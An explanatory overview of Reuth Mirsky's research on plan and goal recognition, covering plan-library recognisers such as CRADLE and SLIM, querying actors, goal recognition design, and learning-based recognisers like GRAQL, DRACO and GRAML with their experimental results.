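# Reuth Mirsky's research on plan and goal recognition

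## What plan recognition is and the problem Mirsky began with

Reuth Mirsky is a computer scientist at Tufts University who works on plan and goal recognition. This means inferring a person's goal, and how they plan to reach it, from the actions they have taken so far. The actor is the person or agent being watched, and the observer is the system that makes the inference. Researchers have studied the problem since the late 1970s, for uses ranging from tutoring software to detecting intruders in computer networks.

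In goal recognition, the observer infers only which goal the actor is pursuing, while in plan recognition it also infers how the actor intends to reach that goal. Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), in *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, define the output of plan recognition as a structure that can include the tasks already done and those still to do. Mirsky and Gal (2017), in *SLIM*, illustrate the difference with a cook. A goal recogniser can label what it observes "baking a chocolate cake", and if things go wrong it can only change the label to "failing to bake a chocolate cake". A plan recogniser also represents how the cook is going about it, so it could help with the next step or prevent a failure. This takes more computation, because many cakes start with flour and sugar and the observer has to keep track of a possible plan for each of them.

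Mirsky began working on the problem at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, where Ya'akov (Kobi) Gal supervised her master's degree and her doctoral thesis, *Plan Recognition in Exploratory Settings* (2019). According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Texas at Austin from 2019 to 2022 and taught at Bar-Ilan University until 2024, when she moved to Tufts.

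### A chemistry student and a plan library

Much of the doctoral work used logs from VirtualLabs, a program in which chemistry students design and run simulated experiments. In one exercise, the student receives four substances, A, B, C and D, and has to find out which react and in what proportions. Classes are generally too large for a teacher to follow every student, so a recogniser might help.

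The most common strategy is to mix the substances in pairs (A with B, A with C, and so on). Other students pour all four into one flask, which is enough to answer the question because whatever did not react is still there afterwards. If the log so far shows only that a student mixed A with B, the student could be following either strategy.

The observer needs a plan library to represent the possibilities, which is a set of rules for breaking each goal down into smaller tasks and finally into observable actions. *Sequential Plan Recognition* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) defines the library as a triple, L = ⟨B, C, R⟩. B contains the basic actions, such as a single pour, and C contains the complex actions, such as testing the substances in pairs. Each rule in R has the form c → (τ, O), meaning that the complex action c breaks down into the actions in τ, which may be basic or complex,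 subject to the ordering constraints O. A rule can allow two steps to occur in either order.

A plan is then a tree. The root is the complex action that the actor wants to achieve, each branching applies one rule, and in a complete plan all the leaves are basic actions. While the student is still working, some leaves are complex actions that have not yet been broken down. Researchers call these leaves the open frontier, and they represent work that the observer expects but cannot yet describe. After A and B, the pairwise tree and the four-way tree both have an open frontier.

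A student may be pursuing several goals at once, so one tree is not always enough. A hypothesis is a set of plans that together explain all the actions observed so far, with each action assigned to only one plan. Several of the papers call this an "explanation".

### Why exploratory software is hard

Mirsky's summary of the thesis in progress, *Plan Recognition in Exploratory Domains* (2016), describes students' behaviour in open-ended programs such as VirtualLabs as exploratory. Students switch between activities, make mistakes and try things to see what happens. An earlier paper with the same title, by Gal, Reddy and colleagues (2012), presented algorithms for this setting that worked offline, on finished sessions. Mirsky wanted to recognise plans while the student was still working, which requires accounting for everything the student might do next as well as the actions already logged.

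The number of hypotheses quickly becomes a problem, because a new action can extend an unfinished plan or start a new one, and the observer often has to allow for both. Mirsky and colleagues counted the hypotheses that an existing recogniser produced as actions came in, first on VirtualLabs logs and then in a simulated domain that another group had built for testing.

| Actions observed | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
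|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hypotheses, VirtualLabs | 19 | 83 | 363 | 2,011 | 11,759 |
| Average hypotheses, simulated domain | 12 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 25 |

In VirtualLabs, each further action multiplied the number of hypotheses by four to six, and some logs produced more than 32,000 after seven actions. In the simulated domain, the number levelled off at around 30. This is probably partly because each simulated log records the pursuit of a single goal from start to finish, whereas in VirtualLabs any pour can be the first step of a new plan. A recogniser that works on simulated logs may therefore be useless in a classroom.

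### CRADLE

The recogniser that Mirsky, Gal and Shieber (2017), in *CRADLE*, designed for this setting takes its name from "Cumulative Recognition of Activities and Decreasing Load of Explanations". It extends PHATT, the Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker, which Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman published in 2009. PHATT builds all possible plans step by step and keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations. (It is also the recogniser behind the counts in the table.)

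CRADLE's library is richer than PHATT's because its actions carry arguments, such as a pour's source and destination flasks, and its rules can require the arguments of different actions to match. One rule treats two pours into the same flask as a larger activity. Another joins two pours when the destination of the first is the source of the second, as happens when a student uses an intermediate flask.

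When a new action arrives, CRADLE searches each of its hypotheses for open leaves that the action could help fill, and grafts on a small tree containing the action wherever the ordering and flask constraints allow. It also adds hypotheses in which the action starts a new plan. Suppose a student pours from flask 1 into flask 2, from 6 into 3, and from 5 into 4. On one hypothesis, the first and third pours belong together because the student is about to empty flask 4 into flask 2, and the pour into flask 3 is part of something else. If the student then pours from flask 7 into flask 3, there are five ways to account for all four pours. Two attach the new pour to the existing plan for flask 3, and three treat it as the start of a third plan.

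Then CRADLE prunes, using up to four filters:

- The aging filter discards a hypothesis when new actions have gone too long without extending one of its existing plans.
- The frontier-size filter discards hypotheses with more open leaves than average, since these involve more guesses about the future.
- The explanation-size filter discards those with more separate plans than average. In the flask example it removes the three hypotheses that open a third plan.
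- The probability filter discards those that are less likely than average.

The aging filter allows a fixed number of steps. The other three filters use averages over the current set of hypotheses as cut-offs, so their cut-offs change during the session. CRADLE calculates probabilities as PHATT does. The joint probability of a hypothesis h and the observations o is P(goals) × P(plans | goals) × P(o | h). These factors measure how likely the actor is to have exactly these goals, to pursue them by these plans, and to choose the observed actions from all those available at each step.

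To handle mistakes, CRADLE classes any action that fits none of its hypotheses as exogenous, meaning that it belongs to no plan, and keeps the earlier hypotheses without adding the action to them.

PHATT is complete, meaning that its output includes the true hypothesis if the library can express it. CRADLE lacks that guarantee because a filter can discard the true hypothesis, so experiments have to show that it is accurate as well as fast.

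Mirsky and colleagues compared the speed of CRADLE with that of a version of PHATT that they had extended to handle arguments. They ran both on 35 VirtualLabs logs of between 4 and 211 actions, with a limit of 100 seconds of processor time. The extended PHATT finished no more than 30% of the logs, and none with more than eight actions. With either the aging or the explanation-size filter, CRADLE finished almost all of them in under ten seconds. The probability filter failed on logs of more than 13 actions because the hypotheses differed too little in probability for it to remove many. The extended PHATT was faster than CRADLE on very short logs.

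The evidence on accuracy is decent but narrower. Chemistry education researchers compared the two programs' outputs without knowing which was which, and marked one, both or neither as correct. They rated CRADLE's output at least as highly as PHATT's in 100 of 105 comparisons, and higher in 64. The first figure includes ties, so it does not mean that CRADLE was 95% accurate. The comparison also required cutting each log to a length PHATT could handle, so the experts judged only the openings of the longer sessions. Every time they preferred PHATT, the student had begun with a plan and then abandoned it, and CRADLE had discarded that plan after the second action, though a teacher may want to see such false starts.

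A test on TinkerPlots, a program for teaching statistics in school, partly filled the gap. The 24 logs averaged about 28 actions each, of which roughly nine belonged to no plan. The extended PHATT finished two logs within the time limit. CRADLE finished 23 but took 43 seconds on average, which is slow for live help. A single expert accepted CRADLE's output as the best description of the student's work in 22 of the 24 cases. In the other two, the student had built two samplers, the devices that generate random data in TinkerPlots, and CRADLE had picked the wrong one.

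The last comparison was with DOPLAR, a recogniser that Kabanza and colleagues published in 2013 and that prunes by probability alone. The test used 50 of that group's simulated logs, each with one true goal out of five. CRADLE's average squared error was 0.044, compared with 0.317 for DOPLAR, and CRADLE's prediction was perfect on 42 of the 50 logs.

### SLIM

CRADLE handles the large number of hypotheses by discarding some of them, while Mirsky and Gal's SLIM (Semi-Lazy Inference Mechanism) makes each one easier to maintain. PHATT connects every action to a final goal as soon as it observes the action. If a baker takes out eggs, they will use a whisk next whichever cake they are making, yet PHATT must maintain a separate full plan for each possible cake, such as chocolate or red velvet, through all the steps that follow.

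SLIM works from the bottom up instead. For each new action, it builds a fragment, a tree one level deep with the action as a leaf, and tries to attach it to the existing trees. The action or its fragment may fill an open leaf of an existing tree. If some rule makes it and an existing tree parts of one larger task, SLIM may instead join the two as siblings under that task. It may also stand alone for now. This produces local hypotheses, which describe what the actor is currently doing without committing to the final goal. Each fragment has a timestamp so that SLIM can check the ordering constraints when it joins pieces that grew separately.

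If the observer also wants the goals, a top-down stage passes the fragments, in the order they were created, to a modified PHATT, which treats them as single actions and connects them to goals. The observer can request this stage for only the most probable local hypotheses, such as the top hundred. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, these lead to the same top hypotheses that PHATT would have found.

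Mirsky and Gal compared SLIM and PHATT on 100 instances of the simulated domain, each a sequence of nine actions, with a library of 244 rules. By the ninth action, SLIM's bottom-up stage took 4.45 seconds on average and PHATT took 9.48. This stage was faster because it had about a tenth as many combinations to try at each step. SLIM held slightly more hypotheses than PHATT, though the difference was not significant. Connecting the hundred most probable hypotheses to goals added little time, but connecting all of them added a great deal.

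So SLIM roughly halves the computation required, which still grows exponentially. The experiment used no student logs, did not measure accuracy, and did not show whether SLIM could handle the growth seen in VirtualLabs.

### Comparing recognisers on the same libraries

By this time the field had many recognisers but no common way to compare them, because each group tested on its own kind of library. *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries* (Mirsky, Galun, Gal and Kaminka, 2022) proposed a shared representation and used it to compare PHATT with SBR, which Gal Kaminka had published with Avrahami-Zilberbrand in 2005. SBR lays out every possible plan in one large graph before the actor starts, so each action only adds a time-stamp to the nodes it matches. SBR can report at any point where the actor might be in a plan, and a separate procedure reconstructs full hypotheses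 on request.

The researchers generated libraries and varied three properties from a baseline: the depth of the plans (one to four levels), the number of alternative ways to carry out a task (one to four), and the number of steps in a task (two to five). They ran 100 instances of each. Depth had by far the largest effect on both algorithms. Extra alternatives hurt PHATT more than SBR, because PHATT has to process each one whenever an action comes in. SBR was usually better on time and memory, and once its graph was built it processed actions about ten times faster. But building the graph takes a lot of resources, and PHATT uses less memory when the library is complex and the observer will see only a few actions.

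SBR gains its speed by limiting the plans it can capture. The original version cannot follow an actor who leaves one plan, works on another and comes back, such as a cook who puts pasta water on to boil, chops a salad and then returns to the pasta. Up to 12% of the instances in a domain involved such interleaving, and the researchers left these cases out of the timing comparison. The exclusion is modest for simulated logs, but in exploratory software interleaving is what made the problem hard, so the timings favour SBR more than classroom data would.

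The study produced a new, faster version of PHATT. Mirsky and colleagues borrowed an idea from SBR, which uses a lookup structure to match actions to its graph. Their version of PHATT stores the small trees it builds for each action and reuses them instead of rebuilding them. This cut the running time by as much as 80% on the more complex libraries, and PHATT could still follow interleaved plans. The same technique did little to speed up SBR, which had a different bottleneck.

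### What the library costs, and what it leaves unsettled

Somebody has to write the plan library before any of these recognisers can start. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* states that the library has to encode all the plans an actor may be carrying out. In TinkerPlots, each exercise needs its own rules.

*Session Analysis using Plan Recognition*, a preliminary study by Mirsky, Gal and Tolpin (2017), shows the work involved. The researchers tried CRADLE on customer sessions at a large online financial company. Experts from the company modelled three tasks: making a purchase, adding an account for an existing user, and adding an account for a new user. Together with the researchers, they also picked out about 20 types of page that a customer must pass through to complete these tasks. Dropping all other pages, and then repeated visits, cut the average session from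 80 entries to fewer than four. For sessions in which a new user added an account, CRADLE produced 146 hypotheses on average without this preparation and 1.33 with it. Most of the reduction came from people deciding in advance what mattered. Even then, few of the sessions that analysts had labelled with a task contained a finished plan for it. Perhaps the customers gave up, or the plan library lacked the route they took.

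Ambiguity also remains after pruning. Purchase sessions at the same company still had nearly nine hypotheses each on average. When the chemistry student has mixed only A and B, the pairwise and four-way hypotheses each contain one plan, so a filter that counts plans cannot choose between them. The observer can wait for more actions, but help may then come too late. Mirsky went on to study asking the actor and redesigning the task so that plans diverge sooner, and later studied recognisers that need no handwritten library. In their 2026 tutorial, Mirsky and colleagues still list actors with more than one goal and observations that fit more than one plan among the field's open challenges.

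## Reducing ambiguity by asking questions or redesigning the task

When a student's actions fit several plans, the observer can ask the student which one is right. Mirsky developed a way to do this with Roni Stern, Kobi Gal and Meir Kalech at Ben-Gurion University, and they presented it in 2016 as sequential plan recognition. The four then worked on changing the task in advance so that fewer plans look alike.

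### Asking about one plan at a time

Mirsky and colleagues point out that asking the actor to describe their full plan, with all its subtasks, takes time and invites mistakes. Asking whether one hypothesis is correct is quicker, but when there are thousands of hypotheses, the answer will nearly always be "no" and the observer will learn little from it.

In their method, the observer instead asks about one plan at a time. The same plan can appear in many hypotheses, so one answer can rule out a lot of them. The observer starts with the hypotheses a recogniser has produced, chooses a plan from one of them, and asks whether the actor intends it. It removes the hypotheses that the answer rules out, then chooses another plan from those that remain. It stops when only one hypothesis is left or there are no new plans to ask about.

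The difficult step is deciding what an answer rules out, because most of the plans are unfinished. A refinement is a more detailed plan, obtained by applying library rules to the unfinished parts of another plan. (Every plan also counts as a refinement of itself.) A "yes" therefore means that what the actor intends is a refinement of the plan in the question. The researchers explain the consequences with an abstract example, which translates into the chemistry task like this. Suppose there are four hypotheses, each containing one plan:

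- H1: test the substances in pairs, with the steps for testing A with C filled in.
- H2: test the substances in pairs, with no further details.
- H3: test the substances in pairs, with the steps for testing B with D filled in.
- H4: mix all four substances in one flask.

The observer asks about the plan in H1, and the student says "yes". Mirsky and colleagues then keep every hypothesis containing a plan that could still develop into the same finished plan as the one the observer asked about. H1, H2 and H3 stay, and only H4 is removed. H3 stays even though its plan lacks the steps the student has just confirmed, because the student may intend to carry out both sets of steps, in which case H1 and H3 each describe part of the same finished plan.

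After a "no", the observer removes every hypothesis that contains the plan or a refinement of it, because a student who does not intend a plan cannot intend a more detailed version of it. A "no" to the general plan in H2 therefore eliminates H1, H2 and H3, while a "no" to the detailed plan in H1 eliminates only H1, because the student may still be testing pairs in some other way.

The researchers proved that these rules leave exactly the hypotheses that could develop into the true one. In the worst case, the observer has to ask about every different plan in the original set.

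The proof assumes a complete recogniser. PHATT is complete but too slow for long sessions, and CRADLE is not complete. The proof also assumes that every answer is correct. One wrong answer can remove the true hypothesis, and the method has no step for restoring it. An honest student can still answer wrongly if they are trying things out and do not yet know what they will do next.

### Choosing the next question

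Mirsky and colleagues proposed three policies for choosing a question, all of which use the probabilities that the recogniser assigns to its hypotheses:

- **Most probable hypothesis:** take the likeliest hypothesis and ask about a plan in it that has not come up yet.
- **Most probable plan:** for each plan, add up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it or a refinement of it, and ask about the plan with the highest total.
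- **Minimal expected entropy:** ask about the plan whose answer will leave the least uncertainty on average.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which comes to 2 bits for four equally likely hypotheses. If P(t) is the total probability of the hypotheses that contain plan t or a refinement of it, the expected entropy after asking about t is

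P(t) × (entropy after "yes") + (1 − P(t)) × (entropy after "no").

Suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses and, for simplicity, that any two plans are either identical or incompatible. If a plan appears in two of the hypotheses, asking about it leaves two whatever the answer, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. If a plan appears in only one, there is a one-in-four chance of a "yes", which leaves one hypothesis and no uncertainty, and a three-in-four chance of a "no", which leaves three hypotheses and about 1.58 bits. That averages about 1.19 bits, so it is better to ask about the plan that appears in two hypotheses.

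The example also shows a weakness in the most-probable-plan policy. A plan that appears in all four hypotheses has the highest total probability, so the policy would select it for the first question, even though the answer must be "yes" and would rule out no hypotheses.

### How many questions it takes

The researchers tested the policies on 100 simulated cases and 35 logs from VirtualLabs. The logs came from two exercises, the four-substance problem and one in which students measure the concentration of an acid. Experts had tagged the correct hypothesis for each log, and the researchers used these tags to answer the policies' questions rather than asking students. PHATT supplied the hypotheses in all the tests. The table gives the average number of questions asked in VirtualLabs before no further question could help.

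| Actions observed | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal expected entropy | 7.6 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Most probable plan | 8.2 | 11.2 | 14.7 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Most probable hypothesis | 8.8 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| Random choice | 9.5 | 14.9 | 24.0 | 36.3 | 27.8 |

After seven actions, the entropy policy needed about a third fewer questions than random choice, but only slightly fewer than the most-probable-plan policy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its advantage was clearer in the simulated domain, where it needed 18.4 questions after seven actions, compared with 21.0 for the most probable plan, 19.9 for the most probable hypothesis and 28.7 for random choice.

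Eighteen questions about seven actions is far too many for a real student. A better policy could probably save only a few of them, since a yes-or-no question can at best halve a set of equally likely hypotheses, and it takes about 14 halvings to get from the average of 11,759 down to one. An observer would have to stop after a few questions, so the entropy policy's most useful result is that it did significantly better than the others over the first five. Mirsky and colleagues recognise that interruptions can disrupt learning, but in their test they counted questions without measuring how much each one disrupted the student.

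In VirtualLabs, the questions usually narrowed the hypotheses to one. In the simulated domain, about 30% of the original hypotheses remained, whichever policy the observer used. The researchers attributed this to ambiguity in the domain itself. All the remaining hypotheses could still develop into the true one, so a truthful actor would answer "yes" when asked about any plan in them.

The entropy policy considers only the next answer, and the researchers planned to develop policies that look several questions ahead. In the 2018 journal version, Mirsky and colleagues analysed the computational complexity of the process and its policies, and examined how a domain's features affect their performance and running time.

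### Goal recognition design

Another option is to reduce the ambiguity before the actor starts. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, proposed changing an environment so that anyone acting in it reveals their goal as early as possible. (This is Avigdor Gal of the Technion, not Mirsky's supervisor.)

Their example is an airport where security staff want to know where passengers are heading. Passengers enter at the bottom of a grid and walk to one of two gates, at the top left and the top right. Each gate is six moves away, four up and two sideways. A passenger can walk straight up for four moves before turning, and until then an observer cannot tell which gate they want. A barrier just in front of the entrance forces everyone to turn left or right immediately. Both gates are still six moves away, but the first move now reveals which one the passenger is heading for.

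Worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) measures this ambiguity as the largest number of actions an actor can take before its goal becomes clear. Formally, it is the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin an optimal plan for either of two goals. In the airport example, wcd is 4 without the barrier and 0 with it.

To calculate the wcd for two goals, Keren and colleagues imagine two agents that start together and each head for a different goal. The agents get a small discount on every action they take together, so a planning program that minimises the total cost will keep them together as long as possible. The total discount must be less than the cost of one action, because otherwise an agent might leave its best route to stay with the other. The wcd is the number of actions they take before they split up. With more than two goals, the wcd is the highest result from any pair.

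The redesign then removes actions, as the barrier does, provided no goal becomes harder to reach. The search considers only the actions in the two plans that currently stay indistinguishable the longest, because removing any other action would leave those plans, and therefore the wcd, unchanged. It picks a redesign that achieves the lowest wcd it finds with the fewest removals. In tests on four standard domains, with 30 minutes for each problem, the search found an improvement in 9% to 47% of problems, depending on the domain.

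The 2014 method assumes that actors always take an optimal route, that actions have predictable results and that the observer sees every action. A passenger who detours to buy coffee breaks the first assumption. Keren and colleagues later extended the method to actors who do not act optimally and to actions the observer cannot see.

### From goals to whole plans

Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Recognition Design*, adapted Keren and colleagues' redesign method to plan libraries, where a redesign removes rules instead of individual actions. Plan libraries can be converted into the format the original method uses, but a library with 251 nodes becomes a problem with more than 10,000 actions. The original method did not always finish on its larger test problems, which had up to 920 actions.

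They also extended it from goals to whole plans and called the extension plan recognition design. A footballer who knows that a teammate is going to attack still needs to know from which side, and whether to expect a pass. Worst-case plan distinctiveness (wcpd) is the largest number of actions an actor can take before its whole plan becomes unambiguous.

A library's wcd is the length of the longest opening shared by any two plans for different goals. The wcpd also covers pairs of plans for the same goal, so it is never lower than the wcd. It is higher when the longest shared opening belongs only to plans with the same goal, and equal otherwise. In the chemistry exercise, for instance, the goal may be clear from the start, but mixing A with B does not reveal the student's strategy.

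The researchers illustrate both measures with a very small football library. A player can defend by running and then blocking. The player can attack either by running and kicking, in any order, or by blocking and then kicking. These are the possible sequences:

| Goal | Sequences |
|---|---|
| Defend | run, block |
| Attack | run, kick; kick, run; block, kick |

If the player kicks or blocks first, the observer knows both the goal and the plan. If the player runs first, the goal could be defence or attack, and the next action shows which. The wcd and the wcpd are therefore both 1. Removing the run-and-kick rule lowers both to 0, because a run now always means defence and a block always means attack. The player can still achieve both goals.

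### What removing rules achieved

Mirsky and colleagues calculated both measures for a disaster-management library called Monroe, a library called Soccer that is larger than the football example, and two sets of 100 simulated libraries. They then looked for the best single rule to remove.

| Library | wcd | wcpd | Cut in wcd | Cut in wcpd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe | 6 | 10 | none | none |
| Soccer | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
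| Simulated, 100 basic actions (average) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 82% | 82% |
| Simulated, 20 basic actions (average) | 3.66 | 3.89 | 49% | 51% |

The savings are smaller than the percentages suggest. In Soccer, removing a rule lets the observer identify the plan one action sooner. In the first simulated set, the largest possible saving was less than one action, and in the second, the saving was about two actions.

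Monroe had the most ambiguity and did not improve. Removing any combination of two, three or four rules did not help either, and the researchers could not try every combination of its 49 rules. Monroe's wcpd is much higher than its wcd because there are many ways to reach the same goal. For example, a plan to restore electricity may or may not include driving to get fuel for a generator.

The results showed that working on goals alone is often enough. The wcd and wcpd were equal in Soccer and the first simulated set, and close in the second. The wcd was also faster to calculate, taking about 10 seconds on average in the second simulated set, compared with 178 for the wcpd.

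Both measures compare one plan with another and do not account for actors who switch between several plans or make mistakes, as students using exploratory software tend to do. The researchers also did not test whether people find a redesigned task easy to use.

### What the actor loses

Removing rules takes options away from the actor. Requiring that every goal stay reachable protects the actor only weakly, and less than the requirement in the airport example that no route become longer. In the redesigned football library, a player must block before attacking, even when there is nobody to block. In the chemistry exercise, the obvious way to make strategies clear from the first pour is to forbid one of them, but the software is meant to let students try things out.

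Mirsky and colleagues acknowledged that removing rules might restrict the actor heavily, and said they were considering gentler changes, such as constraining the order of actions. In the football example, if a player who attacks by running and kicking has to kick first, each of the three possible first actions points to a different plan. Both measures then fall to 0, and the player keeps both ways of attacking.

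The journal version, *Goal and plan recognition design for plan libraries* (2019), mainly improved the search. It added an algorithm that finds and focuses on the plans that are hardest to tell apart. This made the search about ten times faster than trying everything, and in some cases it eliminated all ambiguity within the time limit. But according to *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo, 2024), the redesigns still worked by removal. Somebody also still had to write the plan library by hand.

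Pozanco and colleagues avoid the second problem by having a planning program generate the library. They also use a grid much like the airport to show how many more changes it takes to reveal a whole plan than a goal. Blocking one move is enough to reveal the goal at the first step. Revealing the plan at the first step requires blocking three moves, which leaves the actor only one optimal route to each goal. An observer who needs only the goal should therefore not redesign the task to reveal the whole plan.

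### Choosing between the two

Asking questions leaves the actor free to do the task in any way, and the observer can ask only when a plan is unclear. But questions interrupt the actor, and they depend on true answers, so they are of little use against an intruder in a computer network. Redesigning the task doesn't require the actor's cooperation, but a designer with control over the environment has to do most of the work beforehand. The redesign also restricts everyone who uses the environment, including people whose plans would have been obvious anyway.

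The measures from redesign can also help an observer decide when to ask. On a poster from her time as a postdoctoral researcher in Texas, Mirsky used worst-case distinctiveness to define a "zone of querying" for an agent working with a teammate who has one of two possible goals. The zone begins when the agent's best action starts to depend on the teammate's goal, since before then the agent can help without knowing it. The zone ends when the teammate's actions would reveal the goal anyway. If the goal becomes clear before the agent has to choose, the zone is empty and the agent has no reason to interrupt.

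## Learning to recognise goals from behaviour

Mirsky's more recent work replaces the handwritten plan library with learning. The observer first learns how an actor would pursue each candidate goal, then checks which of these behaviours best fits the actions it has seen. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and learns which ones lead to a reward. In imitation learning, it learns to copy recorded demonstrations. Both methods produce a policy, a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

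This saves an expert from writing rules, but the output is less detailed. The recogniser identifies the actor's goal without producing the tree of finished and unfinished tasks that CRADLE or SLIM would build. Someone still has to list the candidate goals.

### One table of values for each goal

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) sets out the approach and presents a first version, GRAQL (Goal Recognition as Q-Learning). For each goal g, a program practises in the environment and receives a reward of 100 when it reaches the goal and nothing otherwise. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, fills in a table with a value Q_g(s, a), an estimate of the reward that will eventually follow from taking action a in state s. In a maze, a step towards the goal gets a higher value than a step away from it.

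Dividing each action's value by the total for all the actions available in that state turns the table into a policy:

π_g(a | s) = Q_g(s, a) / Σ Q_g(s, a′)

If three actions have values of 60, 30 and 10, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The policy doesn't have to be very good, because the observer only needs to tell the goals apart. In the experiments, 500 rounds of practice worked about as well as 30,000.

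All this happens before the actor starts. When observations arrive, GRAQL compares them with each goal's table and picks the goal that fits best. Amado and colleagues tried three measures of fit:

- **MaxUtil** adds up the table's values for the observed actions. A higher total means a better fit.
- **KL-divergence** measures how far the goal's policy is from one that always takes the observed actions.
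- **Divergence Point** finds the first observed action that the policy considers unlikely, with a probability of 10% or less. The later this happens, the better the fit.

They tested GRAQL on stacking blocks, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and moving around a grid, with ten problems in each domain and four similar goals in each problem. They compared it with a recogniser that Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner published in 2010, which needs a written model of the possible actions and runs a planning program during recognition.

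One of their scores was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the recogniser's predicted goals that are correct, and recall is the share of true goals that it predicts. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high, and a perfect score is 1.

KL-divergence scored 1.0 in all three domains when the whole path was visible. When only a random 10% of the steps were visible, it scored between 0.80 and 0.90, compared with 0.39 to 0.59 for the planning-based recogniser. The planning-based recogniser nearly always included the true goal in its answer, but often ranked other goals equally with it.

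GRAQL's advantage came partly from using the actor's states as well as its actions, while the older, planning-based recogniser used only the actions. When the researchers gave MaxUtil only the actions, it still did better than the older recogniser on the two puzzles. It did much worse on the grid, where it is hard to infer the goal from a move north without knowing the actor's position.

Mistakes by the actor also lowered scores, and no measure was best throughout. The researchers added short detours to the paths, each with two wrong actions and two more to get back. With half the steps hidden as well, KL-divergence's F1 on the blocks fell from 1.0 to 0.40, while MaxUtil scored 0.90. On the grid, both scored 0.50 and the planning-based recogniser scored 0.75.

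### From tables to neural networks

A table needs an entry for every state, which is impractical for something like a robot arm that can take any position. Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, replaced the tables with neural networks in a recogniser called DRACO. Each goal has two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates the reward to come. (Reinforcement learning researchers call the first network the "actor", which has nothing to do with the actor being watched.)

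DRACO can work from images or from the arm's position and speed. It compares each observed action with the action the policy would take in the same state. One version takes the average difference between the two, a form of Wasserstein distance. Another measures how many standard deviations the observed action lies from the policy's average action.

On a simulated arm reaching for one of two to four targets, DRACO usually did better than GRAQL, which had to round positions to a grid. DRACO used 8 megabytes of storage and trained in 14 minutes, while GRAQL used about 3,190 megabytes and took more than 18 hours. The time comparison favours DRACO somewhat because it ran on a graphics processor and GRAQL did not. DRACO still needs a simulator and must learn a new policy for every goal.

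### Goals that change after training

Suppose a kitchen robot can recognise every dish in a recipe book, and someone adds a recipe. GRAQL and DRACO would have to train for the new dish before recognising it. Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024) called this problem online dynamic goal recognition in *ODGR*. In their example, an observer wants to know which town a conference visitor is heading for on a day off, then which attraction in the town, and then which exhibition in the museum.

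The researchers divided goal recognition into three phases: learning about the environment, adapting to a new set of goals, and inferring the goal from observations. GRAQL trains in the second phase, so each new set of goals causes a long delay. The researchers moved most of the training into the first phase, where it happens only once.

Their method, GATLing, learns tables for a few base goals and combines them into a table for each new goal. In each square of a grid, a base goal's table gets more weight if that goal lies in nearly the same direction as the new one. This took 1.56 seconds per new goal, compared with 485 seconds to train GRAQL. GATLing's average F1 was 0.95 on an empty grid, where GRAQL's was 0.98, and 0.96 on a grid with two walls, where GRAQL's was 0.93. But the method relies on a goal's direction indicating the route to it, and the researchers expected it to fail where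 the best action changes abruptly from one square to the next.

In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) instead trained a single policy that takes the goal as an input. In a maze with four rooms, it learned to reach goals anywhere in the maze after about two million updates. A separate policy for one goal learned after about 300,000 updates in one run, but in another run it had still not learned after two million.

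### Learning when two paths lead to the same goal

Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, avoided building a policy for each new goal. GRAML (Goal Recognition As Metric Learning) learns to judge whether two paths lead to the same goal, so a single example path can be enough to add a new one. It works like this:

1. Choose some base goals and train agents to reach them.
2. Have the agents produce pairs of paths. Label a pair 1 if both paths lead to the same goal and 0 if they don't. Delete random parts of the paths so that the system also learns from incomplete ones.
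3. Pass both paths through the same neural network, which reads them step by step and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding.
4. Calculate the similarity of the two embeddings as e^(−d), where d is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.14.
5. Adjust the network to bring the similarity closer to the label, and repeat with many pairs.
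6. When a new goal arrives, obtain one or more example paths to it.
7. Embed the observed path, compare it with the examples for each goal, and choose the goal with the highest average similarity.

Only the last two steps depend on the current goals. In the base-goal version of GRAML, the examples come from an expert or a planning program. In the goal-conditioned version, they come from a single agent that has learned to reach any goal it is given.

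Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML in six simulated environments: two grid mazes, two mazes with a rolling ball, a car park and a robot arm. The table shows the accuracy when half of each path was visible, either the first half or a random selection of steps.

| Environment | Compared with | First half: GRAML | First half: other | Random half: GRAML | Random half: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mazes | GRAQL | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
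| Ball mazes | DRACO | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Parking | Single-policy DRACO | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Robot arm | Single-policy DRACO | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

GRAML was slightly less accurate in the mazes, and its main advantage was speed. In the car park, it adapted to a new set of goals in 36 seconds, while DRACO took ten hours to learn five goals. With expert examples, the adaptation took no computing time, though that figure excludes the expert's time.

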